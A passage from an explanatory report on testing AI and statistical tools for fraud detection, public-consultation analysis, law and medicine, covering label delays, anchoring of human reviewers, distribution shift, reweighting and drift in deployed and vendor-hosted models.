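The tool's true precision is 40% in all three years, but its measured precision falls rapidly. Measured recall stays at 67% because in this example the exposed frauds are a fair sample of all frauds. If regulators find the obvious frauds first, measured recall in recent years will probably be too high.

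Delays in exposing fraud also affect training. Someone using a model on the 2003 accounts when they came out could not have known about a 2002 fraud that the SEC exposed in 2006. Training the model with that case labelled as fraud would give it information from the future, a problem similar to look-ahead bias in a language model. A gap between the training and test years reduces this problem by leaving out the years whose frauds were mostly still unknown at the time of the test year.

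Bao and colleagues chose a two-year gap because, they said, frauds take about 24 months on average to become public. Gow replies that their labels came from AAERs, which take much longer to appear. With a five-year gap, the first possible test year would have been 2006. The model would also learn from older frauds, which may be less like current ones.

A more exact method is to record the date each fraud became public. For each test year, the tester labels as fraud only the cases already public at the time and treats the rest as honest. Some of these labels will be wrong, but a real user at the time would have had the same wrong labels.

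Frauds in the test years also take time to be discovered, and waiting doesn't always help. Bao and colleagues ended their main test in 2008 because regulators had cut back enforcement from about 2009, so many later frauds might never enter the record. The published model's correct flags fell from eight in 2003 to none in 2008. The model may have been going out of date, the later frauds may have been missing from the record, or both.

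### Why most fraud flags are false

Suppose 70 of 10,000 companies (0.7%) commit fraud. A tool flags 90% of the fraudulent companies and 5% of the honest ones.

| | Fraud | No fraud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 63 | 497 | 560 |
| Not flagged | 7 | 9,433 | 9,440 |
| Total | 70 | 9,930 | 10,000 |

Of the tool's 560 flags, 63 are correct, a precision of 11%. For half of its flags to be correct, the tool could wrongly flag only about 0.6% of honest companies.

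These figures depend heavily on how the dataset defines fraud. *Is machine learning really effective in detecting corporate fraud?* (2025) compares nine machine-learning models with logistic regression on Chinese listed companies from 2007 to 2022. Its dataset has 6,790 instances of fraud in 48,746 company-years, or 13.9%. At that prevalence, the tool in the example would have a precision of 74%.

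### The difficulty of testing language models on fraud

Unlike a model limited to 28 numbers, a language model can read the notes to the accounts and the managers' explanations. But there are few published error rates for language models on audit work, and a firm that wants to test one on known frauds faces a dilemma.

A model's training data may include any fraud that became public before its training cutoff, but most frauds in accounts from after the cutoff won't have come to light yet. For a model with a cutoff in early 2026, 2026 is the first full year of accounts that can't be in its training data. With an average delay of five years, many of the SEC's accounting enforcement releases (AAERs) for that year would not appear until 2031 or later, when the firm will probably have replaced the model.

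Private audit files partly solve this problem. Auditors often find errors that the company corrects before it publishes its accounts, so the answers are available within weeks and never appear online. A firm could give the tool the uncorrected ledger and count how many of these errors it finds. This would measure how well the tool finds the kinds of errors auditors already catch, but not the ones they miss.

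### Planting errors in real accounts

A firm can also add errors of its own to a real ledger and count how many the tool finds. The FRC's imaginary firm tests its journal tool on a mixture of real and synthetic data. Suppose a firm plants 100 errors, 20 of each kind, in a copy of a client's ledger:

| Planted error | Found by the tool |
|---|---|
| Invoice paid twice | 20 of 20 |
| Large round sum posted at midnight | 19 of 20 |
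| Sale recorded in the wrong month | 15 of 20 |
| Running cost recorded as an asset | 12 of 20 |
| Fake sale with matching fake documents | 4 of 20 |

The firm knows every planted answer, doesn't have to wait for regulators and can include as many examples of a rare fraud as it needs. The breakdown also shows where auditors still have to do the work themselves. But with only 20 examples of each kind, the 95% interval for fake sales runs from 8% to 42%.

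The overall recall of 70% means little, because the firm chose the mix of frauds in the test. If most real frauds were fake sales with convincing documents, the tool would find about a fifth of them. The test can't show how common fraud is, so it can't be used to estimate precision in live use. It also can't measure recall for schemes nobody at the firm has thought of.

Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. A tester who changes one entry may leave the related stock and bank records untouched, while a careful fraudster would alter those too. Someone other than the tester should check whether the planted entries stand out for irrelevant reasons, such as unusual formatting or reference numbers. If the tool flags other entries, auditors need to investigate them before counting them as false alarms, because the original ledger may contain real errors.

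### What regulators have found and what they ask for

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how the six largest UK audit firms approve automated tools. All six tested tools before using them, for example by comparing a tool's output with the expected output. But none formally measured how the tools affected audit quality afterwards. When firms monitored a tool, they mainly tracked how many teams were using it, typically for licensing.

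Most firms retested a tool only when it changed, and they generally relied on the person responsible for the tool to notice when it needed retesting. One firm required a new test at least every three years. The firms acknowledged that their procedures might not cover the additional risks of AI and were planning changes. The FRC collected most of its evidence in 2024. At that time, the firms used generative AI for chatbots and similar assistance but not yet to obtain audit evidence, so their practice may have changed considerably since.

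In its 2026 guidance, which covers generative AI directly, the FRC suggests testing a tool on ordinary cases, unusual cases, a diverse range of cases and cases that target known weaknesses. For the contract tool, this includes deliberately ambiguous contracts, to see whether the tool refers them to a person. Firms may also release a tool to a few teams first. The FRC notes that these teams often still carry out the usual procedures in full, which amounts to a parallel run.

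The FRC sets no maximum error rate. Firms should use their professional judgement to decide how many errors to tolerate, taking account of how much people will check. In one of the FRC's examples, auditors read the board minutes themselves as well as the tool's summary, so the firm can accept more mistakes in the summary. Nobody routinely reviews the contract tool's classifications one by one, so the firm relies much more on the test results. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes the guidance as a record of good practice, not a response to failings.

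The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has updated its standards for technology-assisted analysis of electronic data. The changes don't specifically address AI or how firms should evaluate their tools (Federal Register notice, 2024). CalCPA, California's accountancy association, reports that the updated standards apply to audits for calendar year 2026. Christina Ho, a PCAOB board member, said in November 2025 that firms need clear guidance on validating models (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances*, 2025). The PCAOB has also asked for views on how its standards should reflect AI, and is setting up a process for firms to consult it about new questions.

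The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards that many countries use. In August the IAASB (2026) proposed changes to three of them, on audit evidence, responding to risks and analytical procedures, partly to take account of new technology. *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework* is open for comment until 15 December 2026, and the board aims to finish the standards in the last quarter of 2027. It also plans to publish guides during 2027 on checking technology before firms deploy it, overseeing its use in audits and monitoring it afterwards.

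## Running the test on public comments

A government that consults the public on a new rule needs to know which arguments people made and how many people made each one. AI tools split this into two tasks, listing the themes and deciding which of them, if any, each response mentions.

To draw up its list of themes, the Department for Transport's tool has language models read the same responses several times in different orders, then merges the themes that overlap. Officials edit the list after reading a sample of responses. Several models then classify each response, and the tool assigns a theme only if most of them agree.

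Mistakes in the list of themes carry over into the assignments, because the tool can't assign a theme that isn't on the list. The department cites a 2024 study by Francis and colleagues, in which a model assigned themes from its own list and researchers compared the results with human assignments from a human list. The best F1 score was 0.45. Current models would probably do better, but a combined score still wouldn't show whether the errors came from listing the themes or assigning them. The department therefore scored the two tasks separately in its blind test and gave the tool the human list for the assignment task.

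### Comparing two lists of themes

Scoring a list means deciding which of the tool's themes mean the same as a theme on the human list. With 12 themes on one list and 10 on the other, there are 120 pairs. The department first checked a language model against human decisions, where it scored an F1 of 0.8, and then had it judge every pair. The model therefore makes some mistakes, and if it accepted matches too readily, the tool would look better on both recall and precision. An organisation with only a few lists could have two people match the themes instead.

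In the blind test, the tool found 124 of the 165 themes on the researchers' lists, a recall of 75%. Recall ranged from 57% to 85% depending on the question. The department then used the tool on 32 questions from live exercises, where officials edited the tool's list instead of writing their own. The tool's original list contained 90% of the themes on the officials' final list.

Both tests included questions from the same call for ideas on national transport strategy, which allows a closer comparison. The blind figures are averages across questions.

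| | Researchers wrote their own list (3 questions) | Officials edited the tool's list (19 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 75% | 84% |
| Precision | 60% | 89% |

Precision differs far more than recall. Researchers who started from a blank page included about three in five of the tool's themes, while officials who started from the tool's list kept nearly nine in ten. Anchoring would produce this gap, since an official needs a reason to delete a plausible theme but not to leave one out. Officials may also have rightly kept themes that they wouldn't have thought of themselves. The department's scoring lowered the tool's score in the live test, because it counted a theme as wrong even if officials had changed only its title.

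Lists from old consultations are harder to score against, because their themes are often much broader than the tool's. Suppose an old list has the single theme "Benefits (general)", and the tool lists cleaner air, shorter journeys and lower fares. A strict judge would count one missed theme and three false alarms, although the tool's list is more informative. A fairer method is to group the tool's themes under the old headings before scoring, and to report the score with and without the grouping. The department plans to explore lists with several levels, which would make this easier.

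### Scoring the assignments

The department's F1 score for theme assignments is an average over responses, so a one-line reply counts as much as a detailed submission. It also gives credit for partial matches. If the researchers assigned themes A, B and C to a response and the tool assigned only A and B, that response scores 0.8.

In the blind test, recall was 90% but precision was only 71%, and a tool with these error rates inflates totals. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 responses truly mention a theme. The tool would find 900 of them but wrongly count about 370 others, so the theme would appear to be in 12.7% of responses instead of 10%. The department gives its users a confidence interval for each percentage, but the interval only reflects how much the figure would vary with a different sample of responses. In this example, it would run from about 12.0% to 13.3% and exclude the true figure. The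 department's guidance sensibly encourages officials to write "a dominant view was" instead of quoting an exact percentage.

The tool's F1 score was 0.75 in the blind test and 0.93 when researchers corrected its assignments on 720 live responses. Besides whether people saw the tool's answers, the two tests differed in several ways, including who supplied the reference answers. Splitting the blind test results by who supplied them shows how much that difference mattered.

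| Reference answers | Questions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, blind | 8 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Department's researchers, blind | 3 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Researchers correcting the tool | 7 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The gap shrinks from 0.18 to 0.11 when only the department's own researchers are used as the reference. About two-fifths of the gap therefore seems to come from the online workers' material or their coding, although there were only three questions, with scores ranging from 0.71 to 0.90.

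Model upgrades probably explain little of the rest. The department made them for later exercises, which supplied six of the seven live questions. The seventh came from its first live pilot, a survey of residents of Kharkiv, Ukraine, and the tool scored 0.94 on it, about the same as on the other six.

### The evidence for anchoring

The department also measured how well people agreed with each other on two questions coded by professional researchers. The table gives the kappa for each question, based on 50 responses per question.

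| | Two people | Tool and a person |
|---|---|---|
| Transport strategy question, coded blind | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Kharkiv survey, tool's answers corrected | 0.75 | 0.92 |

People found the two questions about equally hard. Agreement between the tool and a person was lower than agreement between people when the person had not seen the tool's output, but higher when the person was correcting that output. The samples are small and the texts were different, but the simplest explanation for such a large reversal is that the tool's output anchored the people correcting it.

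The raw percentages for Kharkiv also support this. The researcher who corrected the tool's answers changed only 2% of its decisions about whether a theme was present, while the two researchers disagreed with each other on 9%. If both figures cover the same responses, the other researcher must have disagreed with the tool on at least 7%, more than three times as often.

People also defer to each other. On the transport strategy question, the two researchers coded 50 responses separately and got a kappa of 0.77. To save time on two other questions, each researcher coded one alone and then reviewed a tenth of the other's work, and agreement was 0.99. Those questions may have been easier, but probably not by enough to explain near-perfect agreement.

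On all eight questions coded by online workers, who had not seen the tool's output, the tool agreed with the workers slightly more than they agreed with each other. But the workers' agreement was low, with kappas of 0.34 to 0.54, so this was an easy standard to meet. The department concludes that the tool generally agreed with people at least as well as they agreed with each other, which is true of nine of the ten questions it compared. The exception is the only question that professional researchers coded without seeing the tool's output. Those researchers were more likely to agree with each other because they had developed the list of themes together.

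The blind F1 of 0.82 is probably the most relevant of these figures for an agency whose own researchers would otherwise do the work. The 0.93 is closer to a measure of how much people will edit the tool's output.

### Consult and its reviewers

Consult, the tool the Scottish Government used, comes from the Incubator for AI, a team in the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's *Consult* describes an early test with a typical backtest design. Two policy advisers who had worked on an old consultation each labelled 200 responses to three questions, and a senior adviser supplied the reference answers. The tool, which ran on GPT-4o at the time, chose exactly the same themes as the senior adviser 62% of the time, compared with 70–73% for the two advisers. The two advisers agreed with each other only 62% of the time and made procedural errors, such as skipping a response,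 in 29 of 1,200 cases.

In later tests on live consultations, the tool seemed to do better than people:

| Consultation | F1, tool and reviewers | F1, between reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures (Scotland) | 0.76 | Not measured |
| Water industry | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 0.816 | 0.710 |

The water figures come from the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, which compares the tool with two groups of experts. It also reports that the tool agreed with one or both groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. These percentages aren't comparable, because the tool had two chances to match and each group had only one. The tool could have agreed with both groups only where they agreed with each other, so its average agreement with a single group was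 at most (83 + 55) / 2, or 69%. It could have been as low as 42% if the tool never agreed with both groups at once.

The benefits test was by far the largest, with 125 people reviewing 87,738 responses (Incubator for AI, *Consult Evaluation*, 2025). For each response, the reviewer saw the themes that Consult had already assigned and changed any that seemed wrong. The median time per response was 19 seconds, which leaves little time to consider every theme on the list afresh. However, many responses were short, and reviewers spent longer on long ones, so they were not just approving the themes without reading.

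Under this design, a tool can easily agree with reviewers more than they agree with each other. Suppose two reviewers each change the tool's answer on 20% of responses, independently and never in the same way. Each agrees with the tool on 80% of responses, but they agree with each other on only 64%, whether or not the tool was right. A tool with obvious errors would still do badly, because both reviewers would make the same corrections. The benefits result therefore suggests that Consult made few obvious errors, but it doesn't show that Consult was more accurate than a person.

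The two F1 scores also come from different samples. The 0.710 comes from the first 17,000 responses, which pairs of reviewers checked. The 0.816 comes from another 70,738 responses, which single reviewers checked after policy experts had given feedback on the themes. A smaller test on responses from a campaign website shows how misleading it can be to compare scores from different samples. In the first phase, the tool scored 0.42 and 0.46 against the two reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In the second phase, the tool scored 0.86. Comparing the 0.86 with the 0.48 would make the tool look far better than people, although it did slightly worse than they did on the same responses.

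Reviewers on the benefits consultation added 19,047 themes to Consult's answers and removed 6,498. The Incubator for AI takes this to mean that people were more inclined than Consult to include a theme. Reviewers may also have been reluctant to remove a theme that was already ticked. The Department for Transport's tool assigned too many themes when compared with people who had not seen its answers, but people who corrected its answers found hardly any to remove.

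An agency can measure anchoring by randomly giving half its reviewers the tool's answers and the other half a blank form. If the tool's F1 is 0.90 when scored against the first group's answers and 0.80 against the second's, seeing the tool's answers raised its score by about 0.10. The agency can also alter some of the tool's answers before reviewers see them and count how many of the changes they catch. For example, it could add a false theme to 50 responses and remove a correct theme from 50 others.

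Such checks would suit projects that are still under way. The UK housing ministry's (MHCLG) *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026) describes five local authorities testing a tool called PlanAI on consultations that had already closed. Planning officers review the tool's summaries to check whether they properly capture the responses. An officer who starts from a fluent summary may not notice what it leaves out, so it would help if someone listed the main points first. The *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* found that Consult struggled to identify missing themes in the Scottish test. Consult's developers are still testing it on a small number of live consultations and plan a wider release in 2027, according to Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*.

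### Four models and 1,260 comments

Even a blind test can miss important differences between tools if it only measures whether they recognise support and opposition. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four language models 1,260 comments on a 2016 proposal by the US Department of Agriculture. The proposal concerned which foods a shop must stock to accept SNAP benefits, the federal food aid for poorer households.

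The models first named each comment's main argument in one or two words of their own, using five versions of the instructions. They then chose from 17 categories in a coding scheme that nutrition researchers published in 2018. The study checked the models' stance labels (support or opposition) and chosen categories against hand labels for 150 comments.

| Model | Stance correct | Average number of different themes | Category correct |
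|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium | 96% | 137 | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 162 | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93% | 232 | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93% | 237 | 63% |

The first two columns of figures come from the models' free descriptions, and the last comes from the published categories. An agency that chose the model with the best stance score would have picked the one worst at identifying arguments. With 150 comments, the differences in stance scores could be due to chance, but the gap between 41% and 70% is too large for that.

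The categories matter because officials may read a summary of the arguments instead of the comments. One model might put 300 objections under "cost to shops", while another might divide them into food that spoils, lack of shelf space and a shortage of suppliers. Both models could score 95% on stance, but an official who reads only the first summary might answer a general complaint about cost and never address the shortage of suppliers.

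When the models used their own words, all four gave the same theme for only 1.4% of comments. The figure probably exaggerates their disagreement, even though the researchers grouped similar labels before counting. In one of their examples of deep disagreement, the labels include "Reduced Access", "Access Concerns" and "Food Access", which an official would probably treat as one theme. With the published categories, all four models agreed on 30% of comments and split two ways on another 49%. Some of those splits were unavoidable, because each model had to choose one main argument even if a comment made several. The British tools avoid this problem by assigning several themes to a response.

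The comments and the coding scheme had been public for years, so the models may have learned from both in training. This could have raised their scores, but it doesn't explain why they organised the comments differently from one another. Training on the same published analysis would be more likely to make them agree.

Najera and colleagues recommend keeping each model's answers and sending the comments on which models disagree to a person. This helps find ambiguous comments but misses errors that all the models share. The person may also be influenced by the models. In a smaller part of the study, one annotator labelled 40 comments blind and then saw the models' labels. The annotator changed 21 labels, 12 to a theme that a model had suggested and nine to something new. In one case, a passage quoted by a model showed the annotator that the original label was too narrow. Seeing a tool's answer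 can therefore improve a person's judgement, so it makes sense to show it in live work, but not to people who are producing reference answers.

### The comment that only one person makes

An average score hardly changes when a tool misses a single comment, even one that officials might care about more than all the others. If one of 5,000 responses points out that a proposed safety rule would ban a piece of life-saving equipment, missing it lowers the average F1 by at most 0.0002.

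The Department for Transport's tool searches separately for points that few people make, which it calls "golden insights". In the live exercises, the tool had already found 90% of the 749 golden insights on the officials' final lists. But officials typically read only a sample of the responses. If three people out of 5,000 make a point, a random sample of 120 has a 7% chance of including any of them. Officials usually couldn't notice when the tool had missed such a point, so the 90% mostly shows that they kept what the tool offered. The blind test didn't score rare themes separately.

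In the Consult evaluation, reviewers marked 4.5% of the benefits responses as making a substantive point that no theme covered. That is about 3,200 of the 70,738 responses, and a rare, decisive argument is likely to be among them. The Incubator for AI considers the figure reassuring because it suggests that no common theme was missing. Consult could not choose "none of the above" itself, so without the reviewers nobody would have known about these responses. The evaluation also found that reviewers' changes moved themes by half a place in the ranking on average, but it left out themes found in fewer than 5% of responses, so this result doesn't cover rare themes.

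The probabilities that a model gives to its answers may not help identify mistakes either. The Department for Transport hoped to use them as a warning, but they were close to 100% every time, even for answers that reviewers thought were wrong.

A better test uses old consultations in which a comment changed the outcome. The agency can search its published responses and court cases for 30 comments that led to a rule change or a successful legal challenge, then count how many the tool flags for an official. If it flags all 30, it probably catches at least 90% of comments like these. The agency should also record how many ordinary comments the tool flags as important, because a tool that flags everything would also find all 30. This test can't cover comments that could have changed the outcome but that the original staff overlooked and nobody mentioned again.

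Averages can also hide poor results for particular groups. The Department for Transport compared scores on three questions by age, ethnicity, disability, education, gender and first language, and found no consistent pattern. But the respondents were online workers, who probably write better English than some members of the public, and only 11 were 70 or older. Consult scored almost the same on responses from disabled people (0.819) and others (0.815), although its reviewers had seen its answers.

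People may still need to read every response. The Incubator for AI reports that one consultation team used Consult's software on 800 responses and found that it identified the main themes faster, but the team still had to read all the responses to write the full report.

### What a US agency may have to explain

American law makes rare comments especially important. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency that proposes a rule must usually let the public comment, consider what people submit and publish a statement of the final rule's basis and purpose. The Supreme Court said in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that the agency must consider and respond to significant comments. Whether a comment is significant depends on its content rather than on how many people make the same point.

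In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court voted five to four to temporarily block an air pollution plan for 23 states because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had probably failed to adequately address a concern raised in public comments. Some commenters had questioned whether the plan's requirements would still be justified if several states dropped out. The dissenting justices doubted that they had raised the point clearly enough. A tool that labeled such a comment "opposes the plan" or "concerned about cost" could be scored as fully accurate while omitting the argument that led the Court to block the plan.

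Federal agencies are already interested in these tools. The US health department piloted comment analysis with language models in 2024. Najera and colleagues describe the pilot's approach as centred on human review, and cite it as an example of experts improving the instructions and checking a small sample. They object that in interpretive work, experts who do this are often choosing between plausible readings rather than verifying an answer. The EPA also plans to use AI on comments, and the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, asked for public comments on the subject in 2026.

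No statute specifically requires an agency to publish an error rate for such a tool. But agencies have a duty to consider comments, and one can argue from this that they must explain how they validated the tool. If officials read only what the tool selects or summarises, they don't consider the comments it misses. Courts also expect an agency that bases a rule on a computer model to explain the model's assumptions and methods and to defend them if challenged, a requirement a federal appeals court set out in *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. EPA* (1983). Supporters of disclosure can argue that a model that selects which comments officials see deserves the same scrutiny.

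The main objection is that a sorting tool is more like a junior employee than a model of air pollution. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court accepted that subordinates may sift and analyse evidence for the official who decides. Agencies don't have to publish error rates for their staff, and courts are generally reluctant to examine how officials reached a decision internally. An agency meets its duty by answering every significant comment, however it finds them, and excellent test results wouldn't excuse it for ignoring one.

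The case for disclosure therefore seems strongest when nobody reads most of the comments in full, or when the agency uses the tool's counts to justify the rule. It is weaker when staff read everything and use the tool only to organise their work. In Britain, DSIT acknowledges similar legal concerns about using AI while ensuring that officials properly read and consider all responses.

An agency that might have to defend its tool should write a record of the test soon after running it. The record should include the model version and instructions, the past comments used, and whether the people who supplied the reference answers had seen the tool's output. It should also include recall for rare arguments as well as common ones, and the number of live comments that a person read in full. A challenger could then check whether the test covered the kind of comment they accuse the agency of missing.

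## Judging whether future cases resemble past ones

A backtest with sound reference answers and no leaks measures a tool's error rate on the kind of case an organisation used to receive. If next year's cases differ, that rate may no longer apply. Statisticians call this distribution shift, and its effect depends on what has changed.

| What changes | Law | Medicine | Audit | Public comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
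| The mix of cases | Staff move from email to chat messages | A hospital starts treating more children | The firm takes on cryptocurrency companies | Businesses send more long, technical submissions |
| How common positives are | A new investigation has far more relevant documents | Sepsis becomes more common during a flu season | Fraud increases in a recession | A campaign makes a rare objection common |
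| The rule that makes an answer correct | A court overturns a precedent | A medical body redefines a disease | A new law changes the tax a company owes | A ruling obliges agencies to answer a type of argument they used to ignore |
| How people respond to the tool | Suppliers reword clauses that the tool flags | Doctors order tests because of the tool's alerts | Managers split up payments that the tool would flag | Campaigners vary their wording to get past duplicate filters |

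A change in the mix of cases alters the overall error rate even if the tool is just as accurate on each type of case. A change in the share of positives mainly affects precision, which fell from 71% to 18% in the earlier example when an objection became rarer.

A changed rule is more serious, because it can turn correct answers into errors. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the US Supreme Court ended courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. In October 2025 an appeals court applied the new standard and ruled for the company 3M in a tax dispute with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), according to *Tax Regulations* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. A research tool could have done very well on tax questions from before 2024 and still give the wrong answer to a question like 3M's.

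Changes in how people behave in response to a tool are the hardest to test for, because they begin only after launch. An archive from before the launch contains no documents written by suppliers who have learned which wording the tool misses.

Vendors often use different terms for these changes. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) distinguishes "data drift", a change in the inputs, from "concept drift", a change in how the inputs relate to the right answer.

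### Reweighting the result for a new mix

If only the mix has changed, an organisation can correct for it with simple arithmetic. Suppose a law firm tests a tool on 1,000 past contracts. The tool is wrong on 18 of the 900 simple ones (2%) and 12 of the 100 complex ones (12%), so its overall error rate is 3%. The firm expects 60% of its future contracts to be simple and 40% to be complex:

0.60 × 2% + 0.40 × 12% = 1.2% + 4.8% = 6%

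The error rate doubles although the tool is no worse at either type. The general formula for k types of case is:

future error rate = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₖeₖ

Here w is each type's share of future cases and e is the tool's error rate on that type in the test. The firm can estimate the shares from its latest contracts without knowing any correct answers. If it can't predict the mix, it can calculate which mix would produce a given error rate. In this example, the error rate reaches 5% when 30% of contracts are complex.

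Another way to do the same calculation is to weight each past case by its type's future share divided by its share in the test. A simple contract gets a weight of 0.67 and a complex one gets 4. The 30 errors then count as 18 × 0.67 + 12 × 4 = 60, or 6% of 1,000. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a version called importance weighting, which can handle cases that differ in many features at once.

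Reweighting makes the estimate less precise because it relies heavily on the types of contract that were rare in the test. Twelve errors in 100 complex contracts are consistent with a true error rate of 7% to 20%. Even if the 2% rate for simple contracts is exact, the firm's future error rate could be from about 4% to 9%.

The method also assumes that the tool's error rate on each type stays the same, and a new rule breaks that assumption. Suppose a statute reverses the correct yes/no answer for a quarter of complex contracts, and the tool keeps applying the old law. Because it was right on 88% of those contracts before the change, it is now wrong on 88% of them. Its error rate on complex contracts rises to 0.75 × 12% + 0.25 × 88% = 31%, and its overall rate to 13.6%. Reweighting would still give 6%, since it uses errors counted under the old law. The firm needs to have lawyers redo the answers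 for the affected contracts under the new statute, update the tool's instructions and repeat the test.

Reweighting also fails for a type of case that was absent from the test, because there is no error rate for that type. If 10% of future contracts are of a new type and the tool has a 6% error rate on the rest, its overall error rate could be anything from 5.4% to 15.4%. The only way to narrow that range is to test the tool on some contracts of the new type.

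### Testing in time order

An archive that covers several years can show whether the error rate has already been changing. The tester scores each year separately and plots the results. Here is an invented example with 300 cases a year:

| Year of the cases | Errors | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9 | 3.0% | 1.6–5.6% |
| 2022 | 8 | 2.7% | 1.4–5.2% |
| 2023 | 10 | 3.3% | 1.8–6.0% |
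| 2024 | 15 | 5.0% | 3.1–8.1% |
| 2025 | 21 | 7.0% | 4.6–10.5% |

The average over the five years is 4.2%, but an organisation that starts using the tool in 2026 should be prepared for 7% or more. The worst recent year is a reason for caution but not a prediction, because the worst of several years is partly bad luck. If the true rate had been 4.2% throughout, there would still be about an 8% chance of 21 or more errors in at least one year. The steady rise is harder to explain by chance, which alone would produce a trend this steep, up or down, about once in 200 tests.

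It also matters why the error rate is rising. If complex cases have become more common, the error rate on each type of case will be flat, and reweighting will account for the rise. If the tool is getting worse on the same type of case, the rule or the documents have probably changed, or different staff may have recorded the later answers. A language model's results for the early years may also look too good because it memorised those cases. Comparing it with an older model can help reveal this.

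If a tool learns from the organisation's own records, the tester should train it only on earlier years and test it on later ones, as in the fraud tests described above. Mixing the years would hide any decline in the tool's performance over time.

### Declines in deployed systems

The best measurements of decline come from medicine. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after launch, during which nobody changed the models or their alert thresholds. The table compares their results before launch with those from the seventh month onwards.

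| System | AUROC before | AUROC after | Calibration slope before | Calibration slope after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on hospital wards | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Risk estimated from CT and MRI scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

The scan system's fall from 0.86 to 0.79 means it ranks a patient without the outcome above a patient with the outcome in 21% of pairs, up from 14%. The fall for outpatient diagnosis is small enough that it could be due to chance.

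The calibration slope shows whether the predicted risks are the right size. It should be 1, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme. In the sepsis system's first six months, the slope fell from 0.99 to 0.86, while AUROC fell only from 0.80 to 0.79. A hospital that tracked only AUROC would have noticed little, even though wrong risk estimates can change how many patients trigger an alert.

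The decline was more closely associated with changes in the hospital's data than with changes in its patients. Calibration was worse when more inputs, such as recent vital signs and laboratory results, were missing or late, but it had almost no link with patients' demographics. These associations don't prove that missing data caused the decline. Some of the decline may even reflect the tools' success. The first system predicts transfers to intensive care, so if the ward team acts on a warning and prevents a transfer, the warning looks like a false alarm in the record.

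Older studies also found that models got worse over time. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study of 1.83 million hospital discharge records from 2016 to 2018, in which four models that predicted deaths remained effective for over a year and then gradually got worse. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues that found a decline in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, but warns that this does not mean 91% of pathology tools will decline.

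These models all learned from past records. Comparable figures are scarce for language models that read contracts or comments, so an organisation can't assume its tool's performance will decline at the same speed, or at all.

### When the vendor changes the model

Most organisations use a language model hosted by its vendor, so the tool can change even if the cases don't. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), vendors update a model's weights, safety policies and servers without changing the address that customers' software calls.

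Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, ran identical prompts on the same named model, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, in September 2025 and September 2026. The test measured how the model's proposed investment in a start-up changed with the founder's name and university. The advantage for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and the advantage for French names over White American ones fell from 0.30 to zero.

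The nine effects in the test together changed more than chance would explain, although none individually passed the strictest statistical check. A third run five weeks later showed no detectable further change. Facchini can't say what the vendor altered, and the 2025 run didn't log which model had answered. The test also measured bias, not errors. Still, the results are a good reason to doubt that a dated model name guarantees the same behaviour a year later.

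The other three models in the 2025 test were no longer available by June 2026, at least through the service Facchini had used. Vendors promised anywhere from no notice to six months' notice of such changes. A replacement can also behave differently in ways that are easy to miss. For example, DeepSeek's old model gave founders from elite universities more money, while the new one mainly funded them more often.

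An organisation can watch for changes in the tool by running it on the same 200 private cases every month and after every announced update. This doesn't require new reference answers, because staff only have to read the cases where the tool's answer has changed. Language models' answers vary from run to run, so staff should first count how many change between two runs on the same day. If three answers usually change and one month 20 do, the vendor has probably changed something. *Test Before You Deploy* recommends an automatic check that blocks an update until it meets set standards, which is only possible if the vendor lets customers stay on the old version.

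### Checking new cases without their answers

An organisation can also check whether new cases look unusual before anyone knows the right answers. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) names two standard measures. One is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which suits quantities such as document length and finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 40% of past comments had fewer than 100 words and only 15% of new ones do, the gap is at least 0.25.

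The Population Stability Index (PSI) suits categories. For each category, it multiplies the change in share by the logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old one, and adds up the results. For the law firm whose mix went from 90% simple and 10% complex to 60% and 40%:

PSI = (0.6 − 0.9) × ln(0.6 / 0.9) + (0.4 − 0.1) × ln(0.4 / 0.1) = 0.12 + 0.42 = 0.54

By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.25 is a large change.

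A program can find individual cases that are unlike past ones by converting each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measuring its distance from the most similar past case. The organisation might choose a distance that only 1% of its past cases exceed. If 8% of new cases exceed it, staff should read some of those cases and see what they have in common. They should also check each important group separately, because *TRIAGE* points out that overall stability can hide changes within a group.

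Missing data is another early sign. In Kopanitsa's study, the hospital could see missing and late inputs immediately, but outcomes took between a day and eight weeks to arrive.

These checks measure how much the cases differ, not how often the tool is wrong. With 100,000 comments, a statistical test will detect differences too small to matter. But a new statute can make many answers wrong even when the contracts look the same as before.

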